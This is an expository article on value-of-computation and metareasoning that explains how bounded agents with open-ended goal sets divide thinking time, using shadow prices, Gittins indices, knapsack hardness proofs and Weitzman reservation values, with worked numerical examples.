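# Why value-of-computation allocation breaks down for open-ended agents with unbounded goal sets

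## How does the value of computation divide thought among goals?

The value of computation is how much a computation is expected to improve results, minus the value of the time and resources it uses. The idea is part of metareasoning, which is reasoning about which computations to perform and when to stop. Decision theorists and artificial intelligence researchers have worked on it since the 1960s. The basic rule is that any agent with limited computing power, whether a chess program, a robot or a person, should perform the computation with the highest value and stop thinking once no computation has a positive value.

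Most of the theory concerns either a single decision or a list of problems fixed in advance. But people take up new projects throughout their lives, and engineers have begun to build programs that set their own tasks. To judge whether an hour's thought about one goal is worthwhile, such an agent has to compare it with what that hour would do for its other goals, which keep changing.

### Why an agent must choose what to think about

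Agents need metareasoning because they don't have time to perform every deliberation that might help, so they have to select some. Conitzer and Sandholm start from this limit in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*. Good selection can make up for a large disadvantage in computing power. In their match, the chess computer Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, while Garry Kasparov examined about three and played at nearly the same level. Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to select computations*, attribute this to how selective people are about when to think and what to think about.

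Faster hardware does not remove the problem. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) argues that an agent with more computation has more choices about how to use it. In its tests on three frontier language models and four benchmarks, an agent that reasoned explicitly about those choices beat direct control in every matched comparison at the main budget settings.

Writers on the subject distinguish thinking about how to achieve goals (the object level) from deciding how to divide that thinking (the meta-level). *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of a board game, where the object-level problem is which move to play and the meta-level problem is which sequences of future moves to simulate first.

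The statistician I. J. Good laid the groundwork in 1952 by distinguishing Type I rationality, which follows the axioms of decision theory regardless of the resources reasoning uses, from Type II rationality, which takes those resources into account. In 1968, Good and the decision analyst J. E. Matheson independently proposed choosing computations by how much they would improve a decision. *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (Horvitz, 1987) divides the value of reasoning into what it adds to the solution of the problem and what is lost by using resources on it. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald then treated the choice of computations as a sequence of decisions and applied this approach to a program that plays Othello.

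*Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources*, by Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman, describes a case in which a 75-year-old woman in intensive care begins to struggle for breath and a program must advise whether to use a ventilator. Using one unnecessarily risks a long stay and pneumonia, while leaving respiratory failure untreated risks cardiac arrest. The program can keep refining its estimate of the probability of respiratory failure, but this delays her treatment if she is in failure. On a computer of the time, the gap between the estimate's upper and lower bounds halved about every 36 seconds. The value of computing for longer is the gain from a better-informed decision minus the harm from the delay. The program should stop and advise once no further stretch of computing has a positive value. In tests, the estimate could cross the threshold for a decision well before the full calculation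 would have ended.

### The meta-level decision process

The modern formulation treats thinking as a Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent moves between states by taking actions and receives rewards or penalties along the way. In the version that Callaway and colleagues use, the states are the agent's beliefs. The actions are computations, each of which changes those beliefs in a partly unpredictable way, and one special action, which is to stop thinking and act. Every computation carries a penalty. Only stopping earns a reward, which is the expected utility of whichever action looks best given the agent's beliefs at that moment.

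If each computation costs $c$, then, as Hay and colleagues show, the worth of a way of thinking is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_i \mu_i - cN\right],$$

where $N$ is the number of computations the agent ends up performing and $\mu_i$ is the expected utility of action $i$ once it has performed them.

Suppose an agent must choose between an option that succeeds half the time and an untried option whose success rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If it acts at once, its chance of success is 1/2 either way. If it first simulates the untried option once, the simulation succeeds half the time. A success raises the estimate for the untried option to 2/3, and the agent takes it. A failure lowers the estimate to 1/3, and the agent takes the known option at 1/2. The average of 2/3 and 1/2 is 7/12, so the simulation raises the agent's chance of success by 1/12. Let $c$ be the utility lost by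 running a simulation, as a fraction of the utility of a success. The simulation is worth running if $c$ is less than 1/12. Hay and colleagues prove that the best policy in this case never runs more than $1/(4c) - 3$ simulations, which is 22 when $c$ is 0.01.

The full definition of the value of computation, which goes back to Russell and Wefald, assumes that the agent continues optimally after the computation. Calculating this value requires looking ahead through every later computation, so programs often value each computation as though it were the last. Callaway and colleagues note that this one-step rule is optimal when returns diminish, meaning each computation helps less than the one before it. Otherwise, the rule stops too early. For example, an official deciding whether to evacuate a city ahead of a tornado may need two or more simulations to establish that people can safely stay,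 so a single simulation looks worthless. In one of Callaway and colleagues' test problems, a prediction task that allowed up to 29 samples of evidence, a policy that learned to look further ahead scored on average 20.3% better than the one-step rule, over the range of per-sample penalties where taking more than one sample was worthwhile.

The theory also assumes that, apart from the resources it uses, thinking cannot hurt, because an agent can always ignore the result. *Same Signal, Opposite Meaning* (2026) reports that this assumption fails for agents built on language models, where extra computation can make results worse. The improvement in the definition therefore has to be an expected value that can be negative. Subtracting a penalty for computation from that improvement still works well enough in such systems. Oh and Gobet (2025), in *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*, describe a training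 method by De Sabbata and colleagues that rewards a language model for how much a chain of reasoning raises the likelihood of the correct answer, minus a penalty for each token (roughly a word or part of a word) of reasoning. Models trained this way reason briefly on easy problems and at length on hard ones.

### Several goals, one budget

So far the agent has had one decision to make. With several goals it needs some account of what thought would do for each of them, and the usual one is a performance profile: a function giving the value achieved on a goal for each amount of computation spent on it. Write $f_i(t_i)$ for the value achieved on goal $i$ after $t_i$ hours. An agent with $T$ hours in all then has to choose the $t_i$ so as to

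$$\text{maximise } \sum_i f_i(t_i) \quad \text{subject to } \sum_i t_i \le T.$$

The simple sum assumes compatible goals, which could all be achieved together and compete only for resources such as computing time. In the 1980s, Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy studied a problem of this form, called deliberation scheduling, in which each task has a deadline. *Allocating Planning Effort when Actions Expire*, by Shperberg, Coles and colleagues, restates their solution for the case of diminishing returns, which is to give each stretch of time to whichever profile is steepest at that point. If all the goals have the same deadline, this amounts to giving each successive hour to the goal where it is most productive.

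Take two goals, A and B, and later a third, C. The table lists what each successive hour of thought would gain.

| Goal | First hour | Second hour | Third hour | Fourth hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 6 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| C (added later) | 5 | 2.5 | | |

With four hours to spend on A and B, the agent should take the four largest gains, 8, 6, 4 and 3, by spending two hours on each goal, for a total of 21. Three hours on A and one on B would give 20, and all four on A only 15, even though each hour on A gains more than the corresponding hour on B. If C is added, the four largest gains are 8, 6, 5 and 4, so the agent keeps two hours on A and moves one of B's two hours to C, for a total of 23.

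After C is added, a second hour on B would still gain 3, but the agent can gain more by spending that hour on C.

### The price of thought

Before C arrived, the agent would have lost 3 if an hour had been taken away, because 3 was the smallest gain it was collecting. After C arrived, it would lose 4. This loss is the value given up elsewhere when one unit of computation is spent on a goal. Economists call it a shadow price because the agent gives up opportunities rather than money. *Toward a normative theory of (self-)management by goal-setting* (2023) similarly treats the cost of human thinking as the opportunity cost of the resources that a way of thinking uses, for as long as it uses them.

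With a price in hand, the value of computation applies to goals exactly as it did to a single decision. C's first hour gains 5 at a price of 3, so its value is 2, which is the amount by which the total rose. B's second hour just paid for itself at a price of 3. At a price of 4 its value is −1, and the agent drops it. (When computation comes in whole hours, a range of prices supports each division: anything between 2 and 3 for A and B alone, and anything between 3 and 4 once C is there. Divide the hours finely enough, with gains that tail off smoothly, and each range shrinks to a point.)

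What if the agent could simply buy its computation? Suppose it rents computing time at 2.75 an hour, as much as it likes. Goal A justifies two hours and so does B. When C comes along it justifies one hour, the agent rents a fifth hour, and A and B keep what they had. The agent could have settled the three goals in separate rooms. In symbols, at a fixed price $p$ it maximises

$$\sum_i \left[f_i(t_i) - p\,t_i\right],$$

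and since each bracket involves one goal only, it can maximise the brackets one at a time. Under these conditions additional goals do no harm at all, however many there are. Each goal needs only its own profile and the price.

The trouble starts with the budget. If the agent has four hours and cannot rent a fifth, then at 2.75 its three goals justify five hours between them, and the price has to rise past 3 before the hours fit. The right price is the one at which

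$$\sum_i t_i(p) = T,$$

where $t_i(p)$ is the time that goal $i$ justifies at price $p$. Every goal appears in that sum, so the price depends on all of them, and the agent cannot finish its reckoning for A without knowing about C. The additional goals that matter are those with some hour worth more than the current price. A fourth goal whose best hour gained 2 would leave the division as it was and receive nothing. If the price never fell, such a goal would starve.

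Engineers now use this scheme to divide computation among questions put to language models. In *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation for Reasoning LLMs via Constrained Policy Optimization*, Zhai, Li and colleagues (2026) let a model answer each mathematics question 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 times and take a majority vote, with a limit on the average number of answers. Under this limit, the number of answers given to one question affects how many are left for the others. The method therefore replaces the limit with a fixed penalty per answer, which allows each question to be decided separately, and searches for the penalty that meets the limit. With an average of at most two answers per question, DeepSeek-V3 got 56.2% right on a set of competition problems, compared with 51.7% when every question received two. An allocation made with full knowledge of how more answers would affect accuracy on each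 question reached 57.1%.

*ZEBRA* (2026) and *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) reach the same condition, the first for phases of a job that several AI agents share and the second for repeated attempts at a question. Wherever the agent uses more than the minimum computation, the last unit yields the same gain, and that common gain is the price of computation. The rule is about as mathematically secure as anything in this field, but these experiments set the price for a known batch of work. Zhai and colleagues collected 48 responses to every question to measure its profile before setting any price.

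Computation may not always have diminishing returns. Conitzer and Sandholm point out that algorithms often go through a setup phase during which nothing improves. They imagine a newspaper company planning delivery routes in three cities overnight. With five hours of computing, the most it can save is 2.5, by spending three hours on the first city and two on the second. With six hours, it should instead spend all of them on the third city, which saves 4.

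Wan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shadow Price of Reasoning*, found a similar shape when they varied how long a small mathematical language model could reason. Accuracy stayed near zero up to some minimum length, then rose steeply, then levelled off. Their method estimates that minimum for each question and searches for a cutoff, in expected gain per unit of computation, at which total demand matches the budget. Questions below the cutoff get no computation. When computation was scarce, overall accuracy was up to three times what an equal split achieved.

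On a profile of this kind, an agent has to value a block of hours together. Suppose the agent already has goals A, B and C and considers another whose first hour gains nothing and whose second gains 10. An agent that judges one hour at a time never starts this goal, because the first hour gains 0 and displaces an hour that gains 4. The two hours together gain 10 and displace hours that gain 4 and 5, so the total would rise from 23 to 24.

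### Agents with no fixed list of goals

An open-ended agent has finite resources and a set of goals with no fixed limit, either because goals keep arriving or because it invents them. *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning Problems for Goal-Conditioned Agents* (2023) traces the history of open-endedness and finds that researchers have attributed it sometimes to the environment and sometimes to the agent. If new patients keep coming, a hospital's scheduling program is open-ended because of its environment, since its list of goals grows without the program inventing any.

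Agents that invent their own goals are called autotelic, from the Greek for "self" and "goal". *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents* (2021) uses the word only for agents that represent and set their own goals and reward themselves for reaching them, which excludes agents that follow instructions, however varied. Goals that arrive from outside increase the competition for an agent's computation without the agent doing anything. An agent that invents goals also spends computation on inventing them, which leaves less to divide among more goals.

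One system can both receive goals from a user and generate its own. In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) gave a language model file tools, a memory that persists between runs, and an instruction to write down a task before starting work. The agent may refine or replace a task the user supplies, and it proposes its own if the user supplies none.

Every machine is bounded in some respects. Nachkov and colleagues acknowledge that their agent's design and standing instructions limit what it can come up with, even though its behaviour looks unlimited from outside. A finite program can still have an unbounded set of goals, just as a finite grammar can generate infinitely many sentences. For example, a few lines of code can produce the goal "find the prime factors of n" for every whole number n. At any given moment the agent holds finitely many goals and can list them,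 but the list has no maximum length, and the agent cannot tell in advance which goals will be on it later. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020) observes that the range of possible behaviours may soon become intractable even for the person running the experiment.

Open-endedness has no settled formal definition. *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (2026) offers one that so far covers only bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses which of several uncertain projects to work on next. There is less disagreement about the role of finite resources. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) builds its account of agents on the pursuit of goals under bounded resources, and treats the decision to stop work as one more case of dividing those resources.

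The division of hours among A, B and C rested on four assumptions.

1. The agent knows what its goals are, and has a performance profile for each, before it divides its time.
2. The values of all the goals lie on one scale, so that a gain of 5 on C outweighs a gain of 3 on B.
3. Those values stay put while the agent works, apart from the progress that the work itself brings.
4. Finding the best division costs next to nothing, so that the agent need not also decide how long to spend on deciding.

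## Can each goal be scored on its own when new goals keep arriving?

Under a fixed budget, whether a computation is worth doing depends on every goal that could use the same resources, so a new goal might change every earlier decision. For a large class of problems, the agent can avoid this by using an index rule. The agent scores each goal from that goal's own state and always works on the goal with the highest score. When a new goal arrives, the agent scores it and leaves the other scores unchanged.

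### The Gittins index

The statistician John Gittins showed in the 1970s that an index rule solves one form of the bandit problem exactly. The agent has several projects and works on one at a time. Each hour of work on a project brings a reward and moves that project to a new state, often at random, with probabilities the agent knows. The other projects don't change. A reward $t$ hours from now is multiplied by $\beta^t$, where the discount factor $\beta$ lies between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. Weber's *Multi-armed Bandits and the Gittins Index Theorem* gives as examples the tasks in an in-tray and a researcher's favourite open problems.

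A project's Gittins index is the best rate of reward it offers over any stretch of work starting now:

$$G(x) = \sup_{\tau \ge 1} \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1} \beta^t r_t\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1} \beta^t\right]}.$$

Here $x$ is the project's current state, $r_t$ is the reward from hour $t$ of work on it, and $\tau$ is the number of hours before the agent stops, which may depend on how the work goes. The top of the fraction is discounted reward and the bottom is discounted time.

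The earlier goal gains nothing in its first hour and 10 in its second. If it gains nothing after that and $\beta = 0.9$, stopping after one hour gives a rate of 0. Stopping after two gives a discounted gain of 0.9 × 10 = 9 over 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 discounted hours, or about 4.7 an hour. The goal's index is therefore about 4.7, which ranks it above a goal that gains a steady 4 an hour.

The index also includes the value of learning. Weber compares two drugs, one with 2 successes in 5 trials and the other with 6 in 13. If every success rate was equally likely beforehand, the estimated rates are now 3/7 (about 0.43) and 7/15 (about 0.47). With $\beta = 0.9$, the next patient should still get the first drug, because it has been tested less and could turn out to be much better, which would benefit later patients.

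Weber proves that the rule is optimal by imagining a gambler who pays a fee for each hour of work on a project and may stop at any time. The project's index is the highest fee at which it is still worth starting, which makes it the break-even fee for an hour of thought. If the project goes so badly that the gambler would rather stop, the fee drops until continuing is just worthwhile, and it never rises again. With fees set this way, no policy can expect to earn more in discounted rewards than it pays in discounted fees.

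An agent pays the largest discounted total in fees if it always chooses the project with the highest current fee, because each project's fees never increase and discounting makes early payments count most. If one project's fees are 10, 10, 9 and 5 and another's are 20, 15, 7 and 4, the best order is 20, 15, 10, 10, 9, 7, 5, 4. An agent that follows this order also breaks even, because it stays with each project until the fee falls. Its rewards therefore equal the largest total of fees that any policy could pay, and no policy can earn more.

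Each project's sequence of fees depends on that project alone, so the agent can add a project by merging its sequence into the order without recalculating the rest. In *The Gittins Index*, Scully and Terenin (2025) state the result for a wide family of problems, with or without discounting: if the projects are independent and a project changes only when the agent works on it, a policy is optimal if and only if it always picks a project with the highest index.

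### Projects that keep arriving

The gambler's argument assumes all the projects are there at the start. If projects can arrive later, the agent may leave an old one for a new one before the fee on the old one has fallen, and then it no longer breaks even. Suppose a one-hour goal worth 50 arrives every hour, starting next hour. The agent will spend all its later hours on these new goals and never reach the second hour of the goal that pays 0 and then 10. It should therefore spend its one free hour on the goal that pays a steady 4, even though that goal has the lower index.

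*Arm-Acquiring Bandits* (Whittle, 1981) showed how to fix this. Whittle derived the expected reward of an index rule when new projects continually appear, and checked that this reward satisfies the dynamic programming equation. In that equation, the value of the agent's position is the most it can get from one step's reward plus the discounted value of the next position. Only the best policy's expected reward satisfies the equation, so the index rule remains optimal.

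The index in this result already includes the forecast of arrivals. *On Robust Arm-Acquiring Bandit Problems* (Yu, 2014), a student report that presents Whittle's model, defines a project's index as the smallest lump sum the agent would accept to give up that project and everything that might arrive later. By this definition, the goal that pays 0 and then 10 scores below the goal that pays a steady 4 when the stream of 50s is coming. When a new goal arrives that the agent had already allowed for, the scores of the other goals stay the same.

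Yu also gives the conditions. The agent discounts its rewards, which have an upper limit. It works on one project at each step while the others stay frozen, which excludes goals whose value changes while they wait. Arrivals at each step follow a fixed probability distribution. The agent knows this distribution, and its choices do not affect it. A project can be in only a finite number of states.

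None of these conditions limits how many projects arrive, so an endless supply of goals is not enough to break the rule. But the agent has to know how often each kind of goal arrives. A hospital's scheduling program can estimate this from past admissions. This is harder for an agent that invents unfamiliar kinds of goals, because its list of possible states has to cover them before they exist. If the pattern of arrivals shifts, the agent has to rescore everything.

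The forecast matters less to a patient agent. *Open bandit processes and optimal scheduling of queueing networks* (Lai and Ying, 1988) shows that, under certain stability assumptions, the problem with arrivals becomes equivalent to the problem without them as the discount factor approaches 1. In a queue, stability means that work arrives more slowly than the agent can do it. Interruptions then only delay a project, and a patient agent loses little from a delay. The stream of 50s is not stable in this sense, because it takes up every hour.

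Scully and Terenin note that the index rule is no longer optimal when arrivals follow no fixed pattern, but several results limit the loss. In one of them, an adversary chooses the jobs' arrival times and starting states, while the jobs still develop according to probabilities that the agent knows. A variant of the rule then achieves an average completion time at most twice the best possible. This guarantee applies to completion times measured from time zero. As of 2025, it was an open question whether a similar one holds for the time each job waits after it arrives.

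Goals can also come from the agent's own work, as when a project splits into subgoals. In a branching bandit, each step of work replaces a project with a random set of new ones, drawn from a distribution the agent knows. Scully and Terenin report that an index rule is optimal for several versions of this problem. Fershtman and Pavan (2025), in *Searching for “Arms”*, find an index solution for a decision-maker who alternates between exploring known alternatives and searching for new ones, and their solution gives searching its own index.

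Yu's new result concerns an agent that distrusts its own probabilities and plans for the worst, as if an adversary chose how each project develops. The agent can still decide separately for each kind of project when to give up on it, but always working on the project with the highest index is not necessarily optimal.

### Options that compete with one another

In a bandit problem, each hour of work brings its own reward, but much thinking only helps the agent decide which option to take. Hay and colleagues argue that bandit rules are the wrong tool for this kind of thinking. The rules steer away from options that currently look poor, even though simulating a bad option usually takes no more computation than simulating a good one. They also don't specify when to stop simulating and act.

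Hay and colleagues give an example in which an agent chooses one of three options. Option $U_1$ is equally likely to be worth −1.5 or 1.5, and $U_2$ is equally likely to be worth 0.25 or 1.75. The third option has a known value, $\lambda$. Before choosing, the agent can observe the exact value of $U_1$ or $U_2$ at a cost of 0.2 each.

Suppose the known option is very poor, with $\lambda = -2$. An agent that acts at once takes $U_2$, for an expected 1. If it observes $U_1$ first, half the time it finds 1.5 and takes it. The other half it finds −1.5 and takes $U_2$ without observing it, for an expected 1. The average is 1.25, which leaves 1.05 after subtracting 0.2 for the observation. If it observes $U_2$ first, half the time it finds 1.75 and takes it. The other half it finds 0.25 and does better to observe $U_1$ too, which raises the expected result to 0.675 after subtracting another 0.2.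 The average of 1.75 and 0.675 is 1.2125, which leaves 1.0125 after subtracting 0.2 for the first observation, so observing $U_1$ first is better.

Suppose the known option is instead worth 1. If the agent observes $U_1$ and finds −1.5, it can then observe $U_2$ with 1 to fall back on, which is worth 1.175. If it observes $U_2$ and finds 0.25, it can then observe $U_1$ with the same fallback, which is worth 1.05, up from 0.675 before. The fallback helps more after a bad result on $U_2$, so the order flips.

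| First observation | Known option worth −2 | Known option worth 1 |
|---|---|---|
| $U_1$ | 1.05 | 1.1375 |
| $U_2$ | 1.0125 | 1.2 |

The two columns describe the same $U_1$ and the same $U_2$. Under an index rule, each would have one score, so the agent would observe them in the same order whatever the value $\lambda$ of the known option. But the best order switches when $\lambda$ passes 0.4. Hay and colleagues do prove a limit on the influence of $\lambda$. The values of $\lambda$ at which further computation is worthwhile form a single interval, so as $\lambda$ rises the agent cannot go from computing to stopping and back again.

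The flip depends on the agent being free to take an option without observing it. When $\lambda$ is −2, observing $U_1$ first is better because after a bad result the agent takes $U_2$ without observing it. If the agent had to observe $U_2$ before taking it, observing $U_1$ first would be worth only 0.95, and observing $U_2$ first would be better in both columns. Economists call the version with compulsory observation Pandora's box problem, and an index rule solves it.

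Fu, Li and Liu (2022), in *Pandora Box Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection*, prove that finding the best policy is NP-hard when observation is optional, which makes it at least as hard as a large family of problems for which no known algorithm is fast in every case. They also give an algorithm that gets as close to the best expected payoff as the user likes, though getting closer takes longer. Beyhaghi and Cai (2022), in *Pandora's Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection*, find that the best policy has two phases and that the agent follows the Gittins index in the second. So for options of this kind, separate scores are no longer exactly right, but they are still a large part of a good method.

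A limit on testing time causes similar trouble. Conitzer and Sandholm describe a robot that can dig at one of three sites or choose not to dig, and not digging is worth 1. Gold is worth 5 and has a 1/8 chance of being at its site. Silver is worth 3 and copper 2, and each has a 1/2 chance of being at its site. The robot has 5 units of time for tests. The silver test takes 3 and the others take 2 each. The robot should test for silver first. If it finds silver, it should test for gold next, because copper is worth less than silver. If it finds no silver, it should test for copper. Conitzer and Sandholm prove that choosing the first test in problems of this type is NP-hard, even if each option allows at most one test and is worth −1, 0 or 1.

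### When compatible goals inherit the problem

The options in Hay and colleagues' example are rivals, because the agent takes one and gives up the others. With compatible goals, the agent keeps what it gains on each. If $U_1$ and $U_2$ were the possible results of two compatible goals, and each observation reduced the agent's utility by 0.2, the agent could decide whether to observe each one without considering the other.

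The problem returns if one action has to serve several goals. Someone who wants an interesting job and a short journey to see their parents has compatible goals, but still has to pick one city to live in. The value of researching jobs in one city depends on how good the other cities look, just as the value of observing $U_1$ depended on $\lambda$.

Sharing time can also be enough to prevent goals from being scored separately, if the agent can choose how to pursue a goal. In *Multitasking*, Hadfield-Menell and Russell (2015) study independent tasks that compete only for the agent's time, and note that the best overall plan may include actions that would be mistakes for a task on its own. Suppose an agent with three hours can write a rough report in one hour for a gain of 5, or a careful one in three hours for a gain of 9. With nothing else to do, it should write the careful report. If each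 hour spent on other goals gains 4, it should write the rough one and spend the remaining two hours on those goals, for a total gain of 5 + 4 + 4 = 13.

Hadfield-Menell and Russell conclude that many practical uses of decision analysis are technically incorrect, because the problem under study is usually part of a larger one that nobody has written down. As a remedy, they offer an algorithm that uses upper and lower bounds on the value of each action to rule out inferior ones. An index rule is still optimal if each goal has one way of working that stays best however valuable the other uses of computation are, as long as the goal deserves any work. Scully and Terenin describe this condition as relatively limited in scope.

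### Dividing a fixed number of hours

Even with only one way to pursue each goal, a fixed budget can defeat separate scoring. Take three goals that pay only on completion. P needs 6 hours and is worth 13, while Q and R need 5 hours each and are worth 10 each. With discounting and no deadline, Weber shows that the agent should do such jobs in decreasing order of

$$\frac{r\,\beta^{t}}{1-\beta^{t}},$$

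where $r$ is the value of the job and $t$ the hours it needs. With $\beta = 0.99$, P comes first and the agent then completes Q and R.

Suppose the agent now has 10 hours in all. If it starts with P, it can't finish anything else in the remaining 4 hours and ends with 13, so it should do Q and R instead, for 20. With 11 hours, it should do P and one of the others, for 23. Now suppose it has 10 hours again, but a new goal, S, arrives that needs 4 hours and is worth 8. P and S together take 10 hours and are worth 21, so the agent should drop both Q and R and do P and S. The best plan therefore requires a new goal to change the order of the older ones, which can never happen under an index rule.

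Taking up every goal above some cutoff in value per hour doesn't give the agent the right division either. Before S arrives, all three goals pass any cutoff below 2, and together they would take 16 hours. Between 2 and about 2.17 only P passes, so no cutoff selects Q and R without P. If the agent instead takes up goals from highest to lowest value per hour until one does not fit, its total falls short of the best possible by at most that goal's value. This shortfall hardly matters with thousands of small goals, but with a few large ones it can be a good part of the total.

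### The knapsack proof

Conitzer and Sandholm show that dividing time optimally is hard in general, even for an agent that knows every performance profile perfectly. They start from the knapsack problem, which is to decide whether any subset of items with costs $c_i$ and values $v_i$ has a total cost of at most $C$ and a total value of at least $V$. This problem is NP-complete. A proposed answer is easy to check, but a fast method for finding one in every case would also give a fast method for every other problem whose answers are easy to check.

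Their proof turns each item into a goal. Each goal gains nothing for the first $c_i$ steps of computation, then 1 per step for $v_i$ steps, then nothing more. The agent has $C + V$ steps and wants a total gain of at least $V$.

If the knapsack problem has a solution, the agent can set up the chosen goals in at most $C$ steps. These goals have at least $V$ productive steps between them, so the agent can use its other $V$ steps to gain $V$.

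Conversely, suppose the agent gains at least $V$. Each unit of gain took one productive step, so at most $C$ of its steps went on setup. The goals whose setup it finished therefore cost at most $C$ in total. Their total value is at least $V$, since no goal $i$ can yield more than $v_i$, so these goals solve the knapsack problem. A fast method for dividing computation would therefore also solve the knapsack problem quickly.

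For example, let $C$ be 10 and $V$ be 20, so that the agent has 30 steps. Setting up P and Q takes 11 steps, and the agent can gain at most 19. Setting up Q and R takes 10 steps, and the agent gains exactly 20.

Diminishing returns remove the difficulty, because each hour spent on a goal then gains no more than the hour before it. The agent can take the largest gains first, as it did with goals A, B and C, and no swap of an hour it took for one it left would raise the total. Conitzer and Sandholm accept that returns usually diminish, but say they seldom do so over the whole profile. Besides setup phases, they mention programs that improve a delivery route by exchanging two links at a time. When such a program finds no more improvements, it can start exchanging three at a time, and the route begins to improve again.

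The result is also weaker than the term NP-complete suggests. As Conitzer and Sandholm note, their proof establishes only weak NP-completeness, which does not rule out methods that are fast when the numbers are moderate. One such method builds a table of the most the agent can gain from its first goal, its first two goals and so on, for every number of hours up to the budget. To add a goal, it tries every split of the hours between that goal and the earlier ones. For 100 goals and 1,000 hours, this takes about 50 million simple operations, which a computer can do in less than a second. Each new goal adds about half a million. The running time becomes a problem only if the agent has to divide an enormous number of steps exactly, and it can usually avoid this by working in larger units.

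This table works only if the agent knows in advance what each hour will gain. If results are uncertain, the best next step depends on how every goal has gone so far. *Improvements and Generalizations of Stochastic Knapsack and Multi-Armed Bandit Approximation Algorithms* (2013) considers bandit problems with a fixed number of time steps. An exact solution has to cover every combination of the time and the projects' states, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of projects. Twenty goals with ten possible stages each have $10^{20}$ combinations, before counting the time. With discounting, no deadline and one way of working on each goal, the agent could find the best next step by calculating one index for each of the twenty goals.

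## What is a goal worth before the agent has thought of it?

Even when new goals keep arriving, an agent can score each one separately if it knows how often each kind arrives. An agent that invents its own goals must also decide when to look for another, so it needs to estimate what the search is worth without knowing what it will find.

### The reservation value

Suppose an agent has a block of computing time that only one goal can use. It already has a goal that would gain $r$ from the block. At a cost of $c$, it can come up with another goal, whose gain $V$ it learns at once. If $V$ is larger than $r$, the agent switches and gains an extra $V - r$. If not, it keeps the goal it has and has lost only $c$. The reservation value is the $r$ at which the expected gain from searching just covers the cost:

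$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max(V - r,\, 0)\right] = c.$$

The agent should search for another goal if its current one is worth less than this, and work on the current one if it is worth more.

Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, derived this number for Pandora's box problem, in which a searcher pays to open boxes and keeps the best prize. He proved that the searcher should open the boxes in decreasing order of reservation value and stop once the best prize so far exceeds the reservation value of every closed box. He also interprets the number as the value $r$ of optimally searching an endless supply of identical boxes. After paying $c$ to open a box and finding $V$, the searcher can keep $V$ or continue searching, which is still worth $r$. So $r = \mathbb{E}[\max(V, r)] - c$, which is the same equation rearranged.

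If $V$ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, a new goal beats $r$ with probability $1 - r$, and when it does, it beats it by $(1-r)/2$ on average. The equation becomes $(1-r)^2/2 = c$, so if $c$ is 0.02, $r$ is 0.8. As a check, one new goal in five is worth more than 0.8, so the agent needs five searches on average, at a total cost of 0.1. The goal it ends up with is worth 0.9 on average, which leaves 0.8 after subtracting the search cost.

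When an agent divides a budget among compatible goals, a new goal has to gain more than the computation would gain elsewhere. That threshold replaces the agent's current goal as the standard of comparison.

The reservation value depends only on outcomes better than $r$. Weitzman illustrates this with a firm that can develop two processes for making the same product. The first costs 15, takes one period, and saves either 100 or 55, with equal probability. The second costs 20, takes two periods, and saves 240 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing. At an interest rate of 10% per period, developing only the first is worth 55.5 and developing only the second 19.7. Yet the firm should try the second process first, because the expected value is 56.3 in that order and 55.9 in the other. If the second process fails, the firm can still develop the first, so failure does little harm. Allowing for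 the delays, the reservation values are about 58.0 for the second process and 55.8 for the first.

Weitzman concludes that options with a low probability of a high payoff are prime candidates for early investigation. By the same reasoning, the value of looking for an unknown goal depends on the best goals the agent might find, which are usually the ones it has the least evidence about.

### Discovering a goal before examining it

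Weitzman's searcher knows from the start which boxes exist. *Optimal Search and Discovery* (Greminger, 2019) drops this assumption. In its example, a consumer knows of one mobile phone and can either read a review of it or look for other phones. Discovering a phone reveals part of what it is worth, and inspecting it reveals the rest. Greminger proves that the best action is always the one with the highest value, after comparing three kinds of value: the value of each phone already inspected, a reservation value for inspecting each phone discovered but not yet inspected, and a reservation value for discovering more phones.

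Applied to goals, suppose it costs 0.03 to think of a new goal. Half of new goals are plainly worthless. The other half are worth anything from 0 to 1, and it costs 0.02 to work out how much. The reservation value $z$ for discovery then satisfies

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\frac{(1-z)^2}{2} - 0.02\right] = 0.03,$$

so $z$ is 0.6. An agent with no goals should think of new ones until it finds one that isn't plainly worthless, and then examine that one, because the reservation value for examining it is 0.8. If the goal turns out to be worth more than 0.6, the agent should pursue it. Otherwise it should look for another. If the agent had to examine every goal it thought of, including the worthless ones, $z$ would be only about 0.55.

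Greminger shows that with an endless supply of options, the searcher's expected payoff equals the discovery value. The 0.6 is therefore what unconceived goals are worth to an agent that has no others. To calculate it, the agent must know the proportion of worthless goals, the distribution of the rest, and both costs.

Pavan and Fershtman (2020), in *Sequential Learning with Endogenous Consideration Sets*, analyze a similar case in which each search costs more than the last. The reservation value of searching depends on how many searches the agent has made and on the kinds of option whose reservation values are higher than that of searching. Slightly improving the options below that value therefore doesn't make searching more attractive, even though the agent may end up using some of them.

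Fershtman and Pavan prove that if the prospects of search stay the same or improve, an agent that stops pursuing its current options to search for new ones never needs to return to the old ones, because search already had a higher index than any of them and its index doesn't fall afterwards. If the prospects get worse with each search, the agent may return to its older options. An agent with a steady supply of new ideas can therefore abandon an old goal for good without making a mistake.

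### Rare goals of enormous value

Now suppose that a new goal is worth 1,000 with probability $p$ and otherwise nothing, while every goal the agent already has is worth at most 1. A search still costs 0.02. As long as the expected value of a new goal exceeds the cost of finding it, Weitzman's formula for two outcomes gives

$$r = 1000 - \frac{0.02}{p}.$$

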